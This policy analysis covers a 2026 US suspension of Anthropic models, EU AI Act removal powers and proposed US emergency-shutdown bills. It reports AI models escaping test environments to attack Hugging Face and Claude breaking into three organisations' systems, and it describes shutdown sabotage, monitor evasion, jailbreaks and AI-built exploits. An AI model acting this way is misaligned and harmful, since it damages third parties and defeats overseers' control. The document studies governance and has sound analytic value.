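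Security professionals objected most strongly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised their open letter against the order. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. By 16 June there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders need AI to find flaws in new and old code before adversaries do, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

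How much defenders lost depends on which model they had been using. Fable 5's filters were meant to block even a request to look for vulnerabilities and pass it to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. A defender who used Fable 5 as Anthropic intended therefore lost better help with programming but not much help with security. The roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos lost far more. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, pointed out that most defenders had never been allowed to use Mythos.

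He also thought the letter contradicted itself. The signatories did say both that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at hacking and that losing them was a serious blow. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* adds that some signatories had reportedly spent April warning about Mythos. The letter's two claims can be reconciled, because a tool only somewhat better than its rivals may still be worth having, but losing such a tool for two or three weeks is only a moderate loss.

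The critics' longer-term fear was that developers would remove useful security skills from their models to avoid trouble. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Since then, developers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for defensive security research, and Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.2 block far fewer cybersecurity requests than those on the previous version.

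### Allies, investors and trust in American suppliers

According to Hindustan Times, allied governments had spent months arranging access to Mythos for their departments, banks and companies, then lost it overnight. The order applied even to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance.

The British politician Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, predicted that every nation would now ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". After Congress cut off nuclear co-operation with all foreign countries in 1946, Britain built its own bomb, but it could do so without buying American parts. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that a government that refuses to share a model would sell its allies enough advanced chips to train their own. The European Union responded by pushing for guaranteed access, which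 suggests that it still expects to rely on American models.

Foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell abroad. Kimi K3 gave such customers a credible alternative within weeks, but nobody has shown how many switched because of the June order. Any who did may also have switched because open-weight models are cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 at advertised prices and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

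The risk of another shutdown didn't keep investors away from Anthropic. On 1 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that this risk could interfere with the company's plans to go public. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. When it went public in November, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors might have paid even more without the risk of another order.

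### When a few weeks help defenders

How much a short delay protects depends on how fast defenders can patch. Suppose defenders with the model find flaws at a steady rate throughout a delay of D days, and each flaw takes P days to confirm, patch and install. By the end of the delay, only the flaws found in the first D − P days have been fixed, so the protected share is (D − P)/D, or zero if repairs take longer than the delay. If repairs take 10 days, a two-week delay protects 29% of the flaws and a four-week delay protects 64%. If repairs take 30 days, neither delay protects any.

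Real repair times vary a lot, and defenders may already have a backlog, as they did in June. Extra weeks help more when there is a backlog, because maintainers can finish repairs they started long before. The calculation also assumes that attackers have to wait for the launch, which is often untrue.

A published fix can show attackers where to look for a flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 read the published fixes and used about $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read any file on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. According to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), this worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September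 and 26 October, and took 12 to 48 hours each time. The attack also needed one unpublished flaw, which the model found from scratch in every run. A similar attack on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

If defenders use Mythos to produce thousands of fixes, attackers can study those fixes with a weaker model they already have to find the flaws being repaired. This weakens the case for restricting only the newest model, because the head start then helps only people whose software updates quickly. A software company that cut the wait for updates from weeks to a day might protect its users more than a government would by delaying the next model by a month.

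A delay is useful only while the model is ahead of those that attackers can download. After that, a block stops only the people who obey it. A lead of four to seven months is long enough for a delay of a few weeks but not for one of half a year. That lead is an average over many tasks, and there was none for the simple flaws in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could already find.

An 18-day block uses up at most a tenth of a six-month lead over China, and only if it stops the developer's research as well as its sales. David Sacks has used the US lead to argue against almost any delay. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down safely, and nobody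 had a clear answer. If no lead is defined as large enough, Sacks's objection applies to every delay, however short.

It also matters who can still use the model in the meantime. During the April dispute and the GPT-5.6 preview, a group of vetted organisations could use the model while others waited. The June order left all of Anthropic's customers without Mythos 5 or Fable 5 for two weeks. On this measure the June order was the worst designed of the three, because it took Mythos 5 from vetted defenders to deal with a weakness in Fable 5. Officials could have kept Fable 5 offline until the filter was ready and left Mythos 5 available, unless they had separate evidence that someone was misusing it.

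Short lists of partners also have a drawback. It makes sense to first admit companies that maintain widely used software, because each flaw they repair protects all of their users. But hospitals and water utilities also run systems of their own, which no software company will check for them. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called on AI developers to give organisations like these their best models. Some of the signatories sell those models, but the request makes sense because a head start is wasted if the most likely victims don't get it.

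### Data that would settle it

The most useful figures would be repair times. For each serious flaw that Mythos found, Anthropic and its partners could publish when it was found, when a maintainer patched it, and when most users had installed the patch, without the technical details. These dates would show how much a two-week or two-month delay can protect, and whether maintainers sped up while the models were offline.

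The staggered return of Mythos 5 also offers a rough experiment. On 26 June about half of the organisations that had lost it became eligible to use it again, while the others kept waiting. Officials chose the list, so the two groups were not alike, but researchers could still compare how many flaws each organisation found and repaired before, during and after the shutdown. If the organisations still waiting kept up with the rest, defenders lost little, but if they fell well behind, the signatories of the letter were right.

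Officials could tell Congress, in a classified session if necessary, how many systems they had planned to harden in June and how many they had finished by the end of the month. Incident reports would help to show whether the shutdown took any capability away from attackers, but investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether its safeguards failed, and whether an older or downloadable model could have done the same work. Sales figures would be better evidence of trust abroad than ministers' speeches, especially the share of foreign customers who switched suppliers after 12 June and gave the shutdown as their reason.

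## Laws written to let a state stop a model

Lutnick's June order set no standard for restoring access to the models, and Anthropic had no ordinary way to challenge it in court. A statute written for AI models could fix both problems, which is partly why Amodei and the Center for American Progress want Congress to pass one. The European Union already has such a law. Its provision for removing a model took effect on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the June order.

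### How the EU can remove a model

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before a launch. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's online edition of the act sets out four steps:

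1. *Demand information.* Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documents it has to keep and for anything else needed to check compliance. It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. *Evaluate the model.* *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model if the documents leave doubt about compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of the member states. It can hire outside experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.
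3. *Request changes.* Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.
4. *Impose a fine.* *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the act, withholding information or access, or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93.

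The word "request" in Article 93 has caused some confusion about whether the AI Office can restrict a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that it cannot and that its powers end with fines. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the article's text, but he is right that a fine is the main penalty for refusing. A company with €50 billion in annual turnover would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, and it could in theory pay and keep selling. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make this much harder, but sets no rate for them.

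The law is also unclear about how dangerous a model must be before the Commission can ask for its withdrawal or recall. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal or recall, the law sets only the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission ask for a recall on less evidence than it needs to ask for a smaller change, such as a better filter. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law requires officials to act proportionately.

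The developer has more chance to respond than Anthropic had in June. *Article 94*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the developer the procedural rights that companies selling ordinary products have under EU law. Officials normally have to explain a measure and give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it takes effect. In an urgent case they can act first and hear from the developer afterwards.

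Before the European Commission can fine a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's evidence without redactions, but not the Commission's internal papers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If Lutnick had worked under these rules, Anthropic's outside experts would probably have seen Amazon's report before he could fine Anthropic, but not necessarily before he took the model offline.

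The same regulation gives the Commission more power during an evaluation than a reader of the act might expect. Officials can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that developers need those logs to detect intruders. The final text lets officials restrict logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

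The Commission's fastest power is in Article 5(3) of the regulation, which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the developer broke the act.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the power to issue interim orders from the draft. It argued that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, the finished products built on models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. The Commission kept the power. It can answer that Article 93 already covers restriction and withdrawal, but Article 93 provides for requests, not orders. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so a developer that ignored one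 might be fined only for the original infringement, unless the Commission repeated the order as an Article 93 request. CCIA Europe's members have an obvious interest in a weak regulator, but its legal objection is serious.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission wanted access to Mythos well before it had the power to require it. In May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered its own cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office's powers began in August.

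The AI Office's first test came instead from incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two of its models had generated more than 700 agents that joined in the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic then reported that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the exercise, giving Claude a real internet connection when it was supposed to be in a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

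The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after launch, and separately asked more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that both companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

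Both companies replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Officially, the Commission had only asked questions and was assessing the answers, so four months after its powers began, it was still at the first of the four steps. That pace is reasonable for finding out what went wrong in July but far too slow for deciding whether a model launched this week should stay online.

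The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, depending on the case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, said this was not enough for legal certainty.

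Neither answer fits the text very well. A company normally puts a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and a model that breaks into a website has not been supplied to the website's owner. The Commission has a better argument, which is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Claude was on the real internet, even though Anthropic had not intended it to be. KultureGeek also points to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks from developing them. That duty would mean little if all development were exempt.

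The exemption matters less in a dispute about a launch, because a model that European customers can use is clearly on the market. It could matter for a restricted model that a developer offers only to partners outside Europe. The Commission would have trouble demanding the withdrawal of a model that was never on the EU market, even if a thief or a careless partner could expose European hospitals to it. Scannell also pointed out that a model withdrawn from the EU might remain available on the internet, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using it against European targets.

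### China, Britain and the American states

Since August 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this includes the main chatbots, so officials can stop one by not registering it. But the assessments focus heavily on politically forbidden content, and the rules do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public there. The registration requirement has not stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights that foreigners can use for hacking.

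Britain has no comparable power. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' consent and cannot make them delay a launch. Yet in May it was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder. Voluntary cooperation had given Britain more access than the EU, whose power to demand access had not yet taken effect. The British arrangement works well for measuring a danger, but officials would have to rely on persuasion if a developer disagreed about what to do next.

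California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not let the state stop a launch either. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, release a report on each new frontier model when they launch it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that made it similar to California's law.

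### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The table compares the bills' emergency powers.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
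|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Built with computing worth over $100 million, by companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million |
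| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Review by the department | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Decision within five days of a petition; silence counts as refusal |
| Review by a court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

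The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers models that malfunction. An incident counts under the bill if a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so officials might face the same argument over the Hugging Face attack as the Commission does in Europe. It would also require companies to maintain the technical means to suspend a single user, end everyone's access or shut the model down. Officials could then order something milder than a shutdown, and any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

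The FRONTIER Act also covers misuse, including help with a cyber weapon. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for particular users, purposes or means of access, so an order could let existing partners keep access to a model like Mythos while barring new partners. In each order, the secretary would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state the conditions for lifting the order and identify a repair if one was possible. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. These requirements address most of Anthropic's complaints from June.

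They leave some gaps, though. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department has already published relevant methods, so a secretary who never published any would never need an assessment. The secretary can also pick the official who presides at the hearing. No court could review whether a provisional order was justified until a final one replaced it. Before then, the developer could go to court only to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. That exception may exist because courts usually insist on prompt review when officials suppress speech.

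The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. That would discourage a repeat of the June letter, but an official could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. If a future secretary did the same without mentioning 50 casualties or $1 billion, government lawyers would argue that the clause did not apply. Lieu's bill has no such clause, so it would leave export controls available.

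Much of the FRONTIER Act covers routine supervision, not emergencies. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed private verifier, much as Dean Ball proposed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Another clause would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the summary names California's and New York's laws, along with one from Illinois, as its targets.

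An older Senate proposal came closer to a licence. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a law would make government testing mandatory, and every launch of such a model would have to wait for the department to finish.

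### After the November elections

Neither House bill got far. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on that bill except its referral to two committees. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They will do so in a very different Congress, because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

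Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another plan in November, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Democrats cannot pass any of this alone. They will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump would have a reason to veto the FRONTIER Act in particular, because its exclusivity clause would take away some of the freedom his officials used in June. Trahan may need Republican votes more than the size of the Democratic victory suggests, so the possible loss of Obernolte is a setback.

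### A disputed jailbreak on the third day

Suppose an American developer launched a hosted model three days ago in the United States and Europe. A business partner reports that it bypassed the model's safeguards and gained access to dangerous hacking skills. The developer replies that the flaw is minor and that older models can do the same things. Nobody has reported an attack.

Officials in Brussels could ask for documents and access that day. To take the model off the market the same week, they would probably need an interim measure, which requires some sign that the developer had broken the act. They would have to argue that the developer had not done enough to assess or reduce the risk, because every developer's safeguards sometimes fail and a jailbreak does not prove a breach. If the developer had published testers' worrying results on launch day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, it could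 argue that it had assessed the risk honestly, and officials could reply that it had launched despite those results. An order would apply to everyone in the EU, whatever their nationality, but users in the United States would keep the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act within hours on a preliminary finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the flaw first, but the secretary could skip this step if he thought there was no time and explained why in writing. A few minor bugs could not meet the threshold for action, but a bypass that opened up the model's full attack capabilities might.

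The developer's argument about older models would lead to a difficult legal dispute. Help with a cyber weapon counts under the bill only if it is "not publicly available", which favours a developer whose rivals already sell the same help. But another clause excludes public information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The commerce secretary could therefore argue that Congress did not want one company's dangerous model to excuse another's.

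If the developer asked for a hearing immediately, the secretary would have 30 days to decide. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the FRONTIER Act could end before the department had to rule on the evidence or any court could consider it. For the first few weeks, the developer would have to rely on the secretary to apply the law properly. It would still be better off than Anthropic was, because it would have a written description of the problem and of the repair that would end the order.

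The homeland security secretary probably could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act yet, because there has been no incident outside testing. An official might argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which the bill treats as a loss of control. But if only researchers examining the model are known to have jailbroken it, the bill's exclusion for structured testing would probably defeat that argument, and the secretary would have to wait until someone used the jailbreak outside testing.

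In California and New York, officials could check whether the developer had published the required documents, and sue if it had not. Britain's AI Security Institute could test the reported technique if the developer agreed, and tell the public how serious it was. Chinese officials would face the question earlier, when the developer applied to register, and could also order a registered service to stop.

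The FRONTIER Act fits this case best because it lets officials act on a danger before anyone is hurt and requires them to state what would end the order. Its worst feature here is the wait for a judge. Congress could shorten that wait by letting the district court suspend a provisional order after a week or two if the secretary had produced no serious evidence. The order could still take the model offline on the first day.

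### What nobody has tried

The Commission has never asked a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Nobody knows whether a large American company would comply, pay the fine, or threaten to leave the European market. The Trump administration might retaliate, since Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. No court has ruled on whether the Commission's interim orders are lawful.

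Officials also might not be able to judge a technical dispute fast enough. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These staff supervise developers from several countries, and in November the Commission was still trying to count incidents from the summer. If the Commission had to decide about a jailbreak within days, it would probably depend on outside experts or on Britain's institute.

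Access to published weights would be even harder to restrict. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind an unconnected person who had downloaded the weights before the order. Both laws could in principle stop a developer before it published the weights, but no regulator has tried this either.

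It is also unclear whether American officials would use a formal power if they had one. The FRONTIER Act would make improper restrictions unenforceable, but this would not affect informal requests like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which have no legal force anyway. Officials might still prefer such requests because they require no written finding, hearing or report to Congress. A developer would have more reason to agree than OpenAI had in June, because the commerce secretary could lawfully take its model offline for 45 days before a court could review the evidence.
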